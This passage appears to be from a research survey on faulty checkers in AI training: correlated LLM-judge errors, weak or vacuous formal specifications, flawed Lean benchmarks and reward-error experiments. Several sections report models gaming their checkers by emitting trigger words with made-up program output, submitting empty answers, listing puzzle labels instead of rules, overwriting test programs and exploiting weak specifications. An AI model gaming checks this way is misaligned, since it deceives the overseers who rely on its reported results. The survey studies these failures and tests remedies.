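Choosing judges from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors only slightly. The average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation.

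Some of this correlation comes from the choice of task, since many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous. A judge that disagrees with the most common human answer may have another reasonable reading. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only about 2.7 independent ones.

Better ways of combining verdicts have brought modest gains. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges and estimating each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) instead model the causes of shared mistakes, such as a common preference for long answers, and try to separate their effects from answer quality. On six scoring datasets, this reduced error by 6–27%, with an average of 18%, compared with a majority vote. The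 paper reports an average of 12.75%, but that figure comes from adding errors measured on different scales, so one dataset dominates it.

CARE has two versions, and the better one depends on the data. On one set of human preferences, the two versions were right 69.5% and 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for majority voting. Without labels, a developer can't be sure which to use. The method also has to identify which of the influences shared by the judges is quality. By default it picks the strongest, which will be wrong if the judges agree more about length than about quality. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings in such cases.

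### Stronger generators and changing outputs

Judges tend to accept more of a stronger generator's wrong answers, so an accurate audit can become outdated when a developer switches generators. *Variation in Verification* used 15 models as both generators and judges. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

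The comparison used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so harder questions don't explain the difference. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend, so a Qwen judge favoring another Qwen model isn't the full explanation either. A weak model's mistakes often include visible contradictions. A stronger model is more likely to make an early error, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looks sound.

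Suppose a developer audits this judge on the weaker model's answers and finds that it accepts 95% of correct answers (*t* = 0.95, an invented figure) and 32% of wrong ones (*f* = 0.32). The developer then uses the judge on a new model that is right half the time. The judge still accepts 95% of correct answers but now accepts 83% of wrong ones, so it accepts 89% overall. Correcting that rate with the old audit gives an estimated success rate of about 90%, when the true rate is 50%.

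Training changes a model's outputs, so an audit may contain few or no examples of a checker error that the model later learns to exploit. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that resisted deliberate attacks in an audit but still failed when a model was trained against it. They recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They found no study that directly measured how much audits on fixed outputs understate exploitable errors.

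### The case for using judges anyway

Defenders of LLM judges point out that the alternatives are also imperfect. Rule-based checkers can be less accurate than judges even on questions with reference answers. On a benchmark that Zhao, Liu and colleagues used, GPT-o1 gave the correct verdict 95.7% of the time, while the rule-based checker math-verify did so 67.0% of the time. On a harder version, the figures were 88.8% and 76.0%, though some smaller judges did worse than math-verify.

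Human review is too slow and expensive for most of this work. Chen and colleagues call it infeasible for people to check every answer when models generate questions and answers in bulk. Researchers in the safety audit used a judge to decide what people should label because one attack made thousands of attempts per request. A judge that often makes mistakes can also help estimate an overall rate if people label enough outputs to correct for those mistakes.

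People also disagree with each other, so some apparent judge errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. Kohli estimates that ten human votes on the sentence tasks are worth only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models provide. The estimate treats the people as interchangeable because the dataset doesn't record who gave which answer.

This defense works best for ambiguous language and disputed safety standards, where an LLM judge's verdict may be as reasonable as a person's. It doesn't apply to the content-free responses, which no human grader would mark as correct, or to mathematical answers that a reference solution shows to be wrong.

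## Audits of formal specifications and machine-checked proofs

A proof checker errs far less often than a test suite or an LLM judge because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. Gupta and Joshi discuss a survey that presents training on automatic verdicts as effectively free of reward hacking, because a model can't trick a compiler or a proof checker. They also report a system that translates answers into formal statements and proves them, but its precision is only 84.5%. Since the checker accepted a proof each time, most of the wrong answers probably got through because of errors in translation.

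### What a proof checker certifies

A formal specification of a program usually has two parts. The *precondition* P describes the inputs that the program must handle, and the *postcondition* Q describes the acceptable outputs. The checker certifies that

for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(x, program(x)) holds.

The author's intention appears nowhere in this formula. Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and tries several postconditions.

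| Required of the output | An output this permits for [3, 1, 3] |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | [ ] |
| Ascending order, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Ascending order, same length, only numbers from the input | [1, 1, 1] |
| Ascending order, each number as often as in the input | [1, 3, 3] and nothing else |

A program that always returns an empty list passes the first version, as in the earlier example with names. The precondition can also be wrong. If it requires the input list to be in order already, a program that returns its input unchanged passes. If no list can meet the precondition, every program passes, because there is no input on which it could fail. A specification is *vacuous* if no input can meet its precondition or if its postcondition accepts every output.

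Language models make similar mistakes. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a specification for a function that returns a shortest list from a collection. The specification fixes the length of the result but doesn't require the result to be in the collection. For the lists [1, 2] and [3], it permits the answer [9].

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the verifier reported no errors even though the precondition and postcondition were both wrong. The method swaps upper-case and lower-case letters and returns all other characters unchanged. The postcondition only requires that a lower-case letter become some upper-case letter, so "Q" is an acceptable result for "a". The precondition excludes "+", which the method handles correctly.

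### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system coordinates several computers that store or process shared data. Through code review and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

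The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and, most often, the interfaces between verified code and everything else. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. For example, a proof might assume that the operating system saves either a whole record or none of it. If a crash leaves part of a record on the disk, the proof no longer applies.

The proofs were therefore reliable where their assumptions held. Fonseca and colleagues then built a toolkit to test those assumptions, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

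### Specifications written by language models

People wrote the specifications for those systems, but language models increasingly write the program, the specification and the proof. In 2025, Zhe Ye and colleagues released VERINA, a benchmark of 189 programming tasks that scores each of these separately. The tasks use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In the first published results, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, adequate specifications for 51.0% and successful proofs for 3.6%.

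By April 2026, Ye, Yang and colleagues had reached 86.6% on the specification task with Claude Opus 4.5 (*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, 2026). Their system splits a description into individual requirements, writes tests for each, and repairs the clauses whose tests fail.

Many other studies count a specification as a success if a verifier accepts it. Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 specifications that OpenJML, a verifier for Java, had accepted. Language models had written nearly all of them. Of the total, 22.7% had no postcondition, and 1,888 outputs were just the original method with no specification. In 5.6%, the model had changed the code, so OpenJML had usually verified a different program.

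Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications both held on most correct runs and rejected most wrong outputs. That figure is approximate because the scores matched human raters' judgments of adequacy for 67 of 100 specifications.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues took specifications for Rust programs that a verifier had accepted and checked them for vacuous conditions, wrong verdicts on examples, and differences from a reference specification. Only 42.3% passed all three checks without a flag. Some flags reflect a failed proof attempt rather than a real error, so the share of good specifications may be higher.

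### Specifications that copy the program

A model that is given a program while writing its specification may simply describe what the program does. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that counts the cells in a diamond-shaped pattern of order n. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied its formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, into the specification, and the verifier accepted it immediately. Given the written requirement as well, the model defined the pattern step by step, as the requirement does, and the verifier couldn't complete the proof. The copied formula was correct because the program was, but if the program had returned 2n(n − 1) by mistake, a copy of that formula would also have passed.

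To see how often this happens, they gave three models 903 incorrect C programs and the written requirements, without mentioning that the programs were wrong. A faithful specification should make verification fail. The models wrote 1,730 syntactically valid specifications, and the incorrect programs passed verification against 185 of them. Of these, 111 were automatically classified as following the faulty program and 74 as too weak to expose the fault.

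Their results also show how much a successful verification reveals about the program. In the table, each model and the verifier together count as one checker, and an unusable specification counts as a rejection.

| Model that wrote the specification | Correct programs accepted (*t*) | Wrong programs accepted (*f*) | *t*/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 2.0 |
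| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 1.6 |

If a program is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, passing verification against a specification written by GPT-5.4-mini raises the chance that it is right to only 61%, compared with 87% for a specification written by GPT-5.5. Both models ran with their reasoning mode off, so they might do better with it on.

A failed verification is also weak evidence that a program is wrong, because most correct programs failed too. When a model revised its specification in response to the verifier's errors, the new version sometimes matched the faulty program more closely.

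Proving can be harder than stating the intended behavior. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked models to complete specifications for 303 C functions. The models preserved the intended behavior in 92% of the preconditions and postconditions, but only 31.4% of the functions passed verification. Some prompts already included formal conditions, which are easier to preserve than to write from scratch. Most errors came from unfamiliarity with the verifier, such as its syntax and its rules for reasoning about memory.

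### Mistakes in mathematical statements

Theorems have specifications too, because someone has to translate the informal claim into a formal one. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used sets of Lean problems. Some of the errors they looked for come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0, so a formula can look right but mean something else.

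The checks produced 4,833 findings across 13 versions of the five benchmarks. Most are warnings, such as a division with no guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. For 398 findings, the software produced a machine-checkable certificate of a defect. Half of these concern axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. Ammanamanchi and colleagues counted copies and revisions of the same benchmark separately, so the totals aren't error rates.

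Some defects made problems impossible to solve. Two AI provers solved none of a sample of 20 defective problems, but after corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. Other defects made problems too easy. Repairing weakened statements in another benchmark lowered the provers' scores. In another case, the AI system Aristotle solved a problem attributed to the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the version it proved was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the proof turned out to be trivial.

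Careful experts make such mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues translated the main results of 50 papers from a leading journal into Lean by hand, and mathematicians reviewed every statement in depth. Language models still found mistakes in 11 translations. They also found seven papers whose published theorems lacked a condition, usually a trivial one. Browning and colleagues fixed these before release and had found no more errors by October 2026. By then, AI systems had proved 40 of the 50 statements, so a faulty statement was likely to end up with a valid proof.

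Large translations can hide much cruder defects. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents translated CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, from another proof language into Lean. The first full audit found that 1,091 of the translated propositions had become "True", which takes one step to prove. The project restored the original propositions before relying on further checks.

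### Ways of checking a specification

The simplest way to check a specification is to try it on examples. The sorting specification should accept [1, 3, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 3] and reject an empty list. In the study by Wang, Jiang and colleagues, examples exposed errors in 23.6% of the specifications that the verifier had accepted. The verifier could prove only 63.2% of the rest equivalent to the references, so some of the others probably contain errors that the examples missed.

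Examples can also be wrong. Ye, Yang and colleagues label the correct outputs by running a reference program, so any bug in that program would become a requirement. Testing only the postcondition misses errors in the precondition. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that accepted every right output in the tests and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition excluded every input that the program had to handle.

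Auditors can instead use *mutants*, copies of a program with small deliberate faults, and check whether the specification rejects them. This reveals conditions that look reasonable but are weak. For example, "the list has at least zero elements" is always true, so it can't reject any mutant. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, asked models for conditions that should hold partway through a program. Those from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 0.63 for holding on correct runs but 0.26 for rejecting mutants.

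Mutants can't show that the original program is wrong, because the method assumes that program is correct. Mutant scores can also mislead. In one benchmark that Misu and colleagues discuss, a model got a perfect score while producing verifiable specifications for only 0.1% of the tasks, because the score counted only those tasks.

A proof that a specification is equivalent to a trusted reference covers every input, but the specification will share any error in the reference. Nair and colleagues found a triangle-area reference that constrains the answer only when the base is zero, so it permits an area of 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3. Wang, Jiang and colleagues flagged 61 of 762 references as suspicious and judged 36 of those probably defective. Two specifications can also be equivalent even when a prover fails to show it. Automatic search, for example, failed to prove that "the result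 is x + y" means the same as "the result minus x minus y is zero".

An LLM judge can compare a specification directly with the written requirement, but it may share the author's misunderstanding. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex judged specifications it had written itself and approved 49 of the 191 wrong ones. Judges can also raise too many false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to look for mistranslated mathematics, it found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

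In *back-translation*, a model turns the formal statement into ordinary language, and someone compares the result with the original requirement. This works only if the model describes what the statement actually requires. A model that recognizes a sorting specification may write "returns the sorted list" even if the condition about equal elements is missing.

*AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) uses a stricter version for specifications in ordinary language. A second AI agent has to rebuild the program from the specification alone. In one example, a developer's summary didn't distinguish failing to read a record from failing to delete it, and the rebuilt program confused the two. The comparison relies on the original code and the conversation that produced it, so a specification that repeats a mistake found in both can still score well.

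### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, too many for anyone to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main mathematical library, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They checked the statement, the axioms, and the proof, using independent checkers for the proof.

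The Riemann hypothesis takes only a few lines to state. The Riemann zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Mathlib had contained a formal version for years. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so that version excludes the number 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics.

Checking the axioms rules out a proof that assumes its own conclusion. Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. The tool in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) looks for unfinished steps instead, so it would count a proof as complete even if it relied on an axiom the project had added.

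Independent checkers guard against bugs in Lean itself. In versions before 4.20, one command could report success without producing a theorem that Lean's core had checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this fault behind at least three proofs credited to the AI prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes separate computer checks that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran for the Riemann hypothesis, which confirmed both the original proof and a later version of 76,000 lines.

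The statement is easier to trust than most specifications, and not only because it is short. It dates from 1859, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Its formal version existed before the proof, so the AI couldn't adapt it to what it could prove. Mathlib also contains many theorems about the zeta function, such as its exact value at 2, and a wrong definition of the function would probably have made some of them impossible to prove.

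Other mathematics is harder to state. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that a team of experts once needed a month just to translate the statement of one key theorem. Software specifications are often even longer, usually new, and likely to change with the product. To specify safe behavior, people would first have to agree on what counts as harm, and the specification would have to cover situations nobody has yet imagined.

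### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose formal guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. The approach has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** checks a proof that the AI meets the specification, according to the world model.

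Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam. The world model predicts the water level from rainfall and gate positions, and the specification limits the yearly chance of an overflow to one in a million. If the model leaves out floating debris that can block a gate, the dam may still overflow even if the proof is valid. If the specification covers only overflow, the AI could meet it by emptying the reservoir and leaving a city without water. The world model and the specification are therefore both oracles in the software-testing sense, and the proof can't show that either is right.

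Andrew Dickson developed the objection about world models in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, and Dickson argues that they can at best give guarantees about rough approximations of how an AI will behave in the physical world. Many of the most serious threats involve people and biology, which nobody can model in enough detail.

Proponents reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything. It can represent uncertainty and use cautious assumptions, and people can inspect these more easily in an explicit model than those hidden inside a neural network. Proponents also suggest starting with well-understood systems. Safeguarded AI, a British government-funded program that Dalrymple led, chose applications such as balancing electricity grids. This is a good answer for a dam or a grid, where engineers already have tested models. It is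 less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, because caution about known uncertainties doesn't cover effects the model omits.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the proposal, and colleagues later tried to reduce the dependence on a single world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers many theories of the world and weighs them by how well they fit the data. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under a theory with 90% probability, and a 40% chance under another with 10% probability. The average risk is about 4%, but a cautious rule would use the 40% figure as long as the second theory remains plausible. The mathematical bounds still require the true theory to be among the candidates, and someone still has to define harm.

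Tan encountered the specification problem in a much simpler setting, in a thesis supervised by Max Tegmark, another co-author of the proposal. Tan trained language models to write programs that a verifier would accept. Verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. Tan then removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the models revise their programs using the verifier's error messages. On the remaining tasks, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

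## Training experiments with wrong rewards

Tan's models learned to exploit weak specifications, but training against a faulty checker can also improve a model almost as much as a perfect checker would, or cause it to lose nearly all its ability. To find out why the results differ, researchers train a model on a reward they know is wrong and measure its real progress with a better checker that isn't used in training.

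### Optimizing a reward model too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They used its comparisons of 90,000 pairs of replies to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, by best-of-N selection or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

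The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and later fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, these curves fit the gain in gold score well:

best-of-N: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α reflects the early improvement, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. The best-of-N gain peaks at *d* = α/2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 outputs. Picking the best of 200 billion would reduce the gain to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

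Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores, though training on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. A larger language model gained less from the optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model.

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, if the quality of replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K* can raise average quality by no more than

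σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Letting *K* grow much faster than the logarithm of *M* therefore brings no further benefit and risks over-optimization.

In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gold score closely followed √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons and ranged from 600 to 300,000. This growth is slow, since √log *M* rises by only 40% across that 500-fold range. For the smallest proxy, log *M* fit about equally well. The experiments only selected or reweighted existing outputs, so the rule still needs to be tested in actual training.

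*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline with direct preference optimization, which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model. Where there is a reward model, retraining it on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

This also happens with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the score the model was trained on climbed to 72%, while the gold score on a different set of health questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600.

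### Random errors

Random errors do much less damage. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on math problems and reversed the rewards on a random share of the questions, so that correct answers to those questions scored 0 and wrong ones scored 1. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without errors. At 50% the model failed to learn, as the theory for random errors predicts, because *J* is then zero.

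Other experiments show less tolerance. Gupta and Joshi list several exceptions:

- **The model matters.** Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions reversed. *J* was 0.4, so the theory predicts only slower learning.
- **So does the way the errors are spread.** Lv and colleagues expected little harm from reversing individual rewards instead of whole questions. But in experiments by Plesner and colleagues, reversing 10% of individual rewards cost 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups cost at most 2.
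- **The training setup can make things worse.** In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, random errors cost anywhere from 0.2 to 30.7 points. That study used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, and it left out *clipping*, a common limit on how far one update can change an output's probability. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

A wrong answer key does more harm than random reversals. Earlier work suggested that training on "100% incorrect" answers lowered performance by only about 5%. In a post on the website of the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang report that many of those answers were correct. With a cleaner set of wrong answers, accuracy fell by more than 9%. The wrong answers came from the model's own mistakes, so training rewarded mistakes that the model already tended to make.

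### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Kazuki Egashira and colleagues compared kinds of checker error under controlled conditions. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and added errors to the checker. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6% of the sums right and OLMo3-7B, an open model from another developer, got 16.2%.

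| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

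The two trigger words had very different effects because the models wrote different kinds of answers around them. With "Certainly", a model opened politely and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Soon the checker accepted nearly everything, so no output scored above its group's average and learning stopped. With "python", the model wrote a short program and made up the program's output, and training reinforced the made-up results along with the word. For the sum above, the model reported −33.054 instead of 79.637.

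Egashira and colleagues use two quantities to predict which triggers do this kind of damage. The first is how often the model produces the trigger before training. The second is the trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average score that outputs containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker after the usual comparison with the group. It is positive if outputs with the trigger are right more often than the rest.

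They tested this with dozens of three-word phrases. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs at the start, and the model ended up repeating its instructions over and over, with 2% accuracy. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs. The phrase faded as the model learned to answer correctly, and accuracy reached 89%. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage, such as "to the result", spread even when they were rare at first, and accuracy leveled off at around 70% in the two examples given.

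Whether the model exploits an error also depends on how reliably the checker makes it. When the checker accepted "python" only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with no errors. Gupta and Joshi say this happened because the conditional advantage was too low. But a perfect checker determines the conditional advantage, so it doesn't depend on how often the faulty checker accepts "python".

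Comparing average rewards gives a better explanation. Suppose the python-style answers are always wrong. If the trigger always works, these answers earn an average reward of 1, which honest arithmetic can't beat. If the trigger works half the time, they earn 0.5, and honest arithmetic becomes the better option once the model gets more than half of the sums right. The result at 80% reliability fits this explanation, since Qwen's accuracy first fell as if it would collapse, then began to recover after about 100 steps.

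An exploitable error is dangerous if the model produces the trigger often enough to be rewarded for it, and if doing so earns more reward than trying to answer correctly. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote the trigger "python" during training, so it learned normally.

A checker with a lower overall error rate can lead to worse training results. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer with one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start of training, but it led to worse results, probably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

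Rejecting correct answers was less harmful, because models learned to avoid the rejections. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo confused the language detector by inserting repeated English words. Both models then learned arithmetic, after a delay.

### Predicting which loophole a model will find

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, apply similar reasoning to LLM judges. They define a loophole's *exposure* as how often the untrained model produces a pattern, multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. If 2% of outputs show the pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, a training step with 256 outputs contains about three rewarded examples of the pattern.

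One study trained a small Qwen model against seven judges and tracked 14 patterns, such as a lone bracket or a stock opening phrase. The model came to exploit a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first loophole it exploited was the pattern with the highest exposure. Picking the pattern that the judge accepted most often would have correctly predicted the first loophole in only six.

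Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. By the calculation in the first section, a fake answer that earns the only reward in a group of eight outputs scores +2.65. If the judge accepts six of the eight, each accepted output scores only +0.58. On hard problems, the group often contains no correct answers, so a fake answer that the judge accepts scores higher and the model learns more from it.

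Lyu and colleagues had to introduce the patterns by fine-tuning the model on examples of them. Without this, the patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 outputs, and training for 300 steps led to no exploitation. The experiments therefore show which loophole a model exploits first once it has learned the patterns, but not how often models learn such patterns on their own.

### Errors in existing checkers

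In all these experiments, researchers deliberately introduced either the checker's error or the model's habit of exploiting it. Some models have found existing faults in a checker on their own.

One such fault was in a checker for logic puzzles. The model has to find the rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, for example that trains carrying red cars go east. The checker tests only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train in the puzzle. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models trained this way stopped looking for rules and listed each train's direction instead. According to Gupta and Joshi, the reward and the true score began to diverge after about 250 steps.

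The training run described earlier was ruined because an LLM judge approved answers with no content, and the same error has occurred in other runs. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) describes 20 training runs on two sets of math problems in which the judge wrongly accepted 13,190 outputs, 11,594 of them empty. Models can switch to empty answers abruptly. One model wrote coherent solutions for 150 steps, then rapidly shortened them, and was submitting nothing by step 170.

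Weak tests for short Python programs had a much milder effect. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained two versions of the same model on 250 tasks from MBPP. One was rewarded using the original tests, about three per task, and the other using roughly 100 extra tests per task. The original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, however, the version trained on the stricter tests was ahead by only 0.20 points, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75.

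Some of the extra reward went to correct programs. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, Zhang judged about 48% truly wrong. The rest had failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests.

But more than 1,300 rewards still went to wrong programs, and the model didn't learn to write more of them. The share of rewards that went to programs failing the extra tests stayed flat over 400 steps. It didn't grow in two other small models over 800 steps either, though Zhang could have missed a slow rise in one of them.

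The likely reason is that these wrong programs had little in common. On the task that produced the most of them, all 55 were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, so the tests rewarded existing errors rather than teaching a new trick. A missing test helps only certain wrong programs on a single task, whereas a word like "python" earns a reward on every question, so a model that learns to use it on one question benefits on the next.

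The models in this experiment had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger ones. Training on the original tests may also have hurt performance on new tasks whose original tests were weak. The main model did 1.6 points worse on these tasks when trained that way, but a second model did 1.4 points better.

### Gaming inherited from training data

A model can learn to game its checker before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often start with *distillation*, in which a model learns from another model's worked solutions. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarize, the model could overwrite the program that tested its answers, and 1.2% of the worked solutions did something similar.

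Two of the six models that learned from these solutions began gaming the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Two of eight models also learned to game the tests without the distillation, but their true performance leveled off. With so few models, the difference in how many gamed the tests means little, but the difference in severity is more suggestive and fits the finding that a trigger's starting frequency matters.

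If a developer uses a faulty checker to filter worked solutions for training, solutions that fool the checker pass the filter, and a model trained on them can learn to game the checker too. This inherited gaming disappeared when Khalifa and colleagues filtered by true correctness instead.

### Random rewards that improved Qwen models

When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on completely random rewards, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. According to the theory for random errors, such rewards shouldn't help. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

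Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which they argue strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, even if the rewards carry no information. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tends to reason in a style like computer code, which happens to work well on these problems.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the text for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside Qwen models for evidence for the hypothesis that training with uninformative rewards makes them retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

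*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping has too small an effect to matter and that the results depend on the strength of the starting model. Gupta and Joshi note that it also found gains in models outside the Qwen family. Part of the disagreement may come from the prompts. One earlier study left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and Qwen's math models are so sensitive to format that this could shift their starting scores considerably.

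More recent experiments with OLMo-2 support the idea that the starting model matters, but they don't settle why. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that one version of the model changed more than another when both were trained on the same outputs with the same random rewards. The results of training on meaningless text also differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included a math instruction.

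These explanations are compatible, since a strong model may have both useful habits and memorized answers for training to bring out. Either would make a bad reward look better than it is. Lv and colleagues rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B only for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers, and its accuracy peaked at 70.21%. Accuracy later fell because the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space for an answer. But the same model failed to learn when they reversed the rewards on half of the questions, so random rewards don't always help, even among Qwen models.

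### Remedies tested in training

Researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of error.

| Remedy | Error it was tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the gradient for false rejections | Rejection of correct answers because of their format | Score of 31.2 instead of 20.4 |
| Retraining the judge on known triggers | Approval of empty and similar answers | No collapses, compared with eight before |
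| Testing a logic rule on equivalent puzzles | Listing labels instead of finding a rule | Shortcut eliminated |
| Replacing weak tests | Acceptance of wrong programs on particular tasks | Inflated reward gone, but almost no gain on new tasks |
| Using a perfect checker every tenth step | Triggers that make accuracy level off | Slower learning, but most of the lost accuracy recovered |
| Using a perfect checker every second step | The "python" trigger | Collapse prevented |

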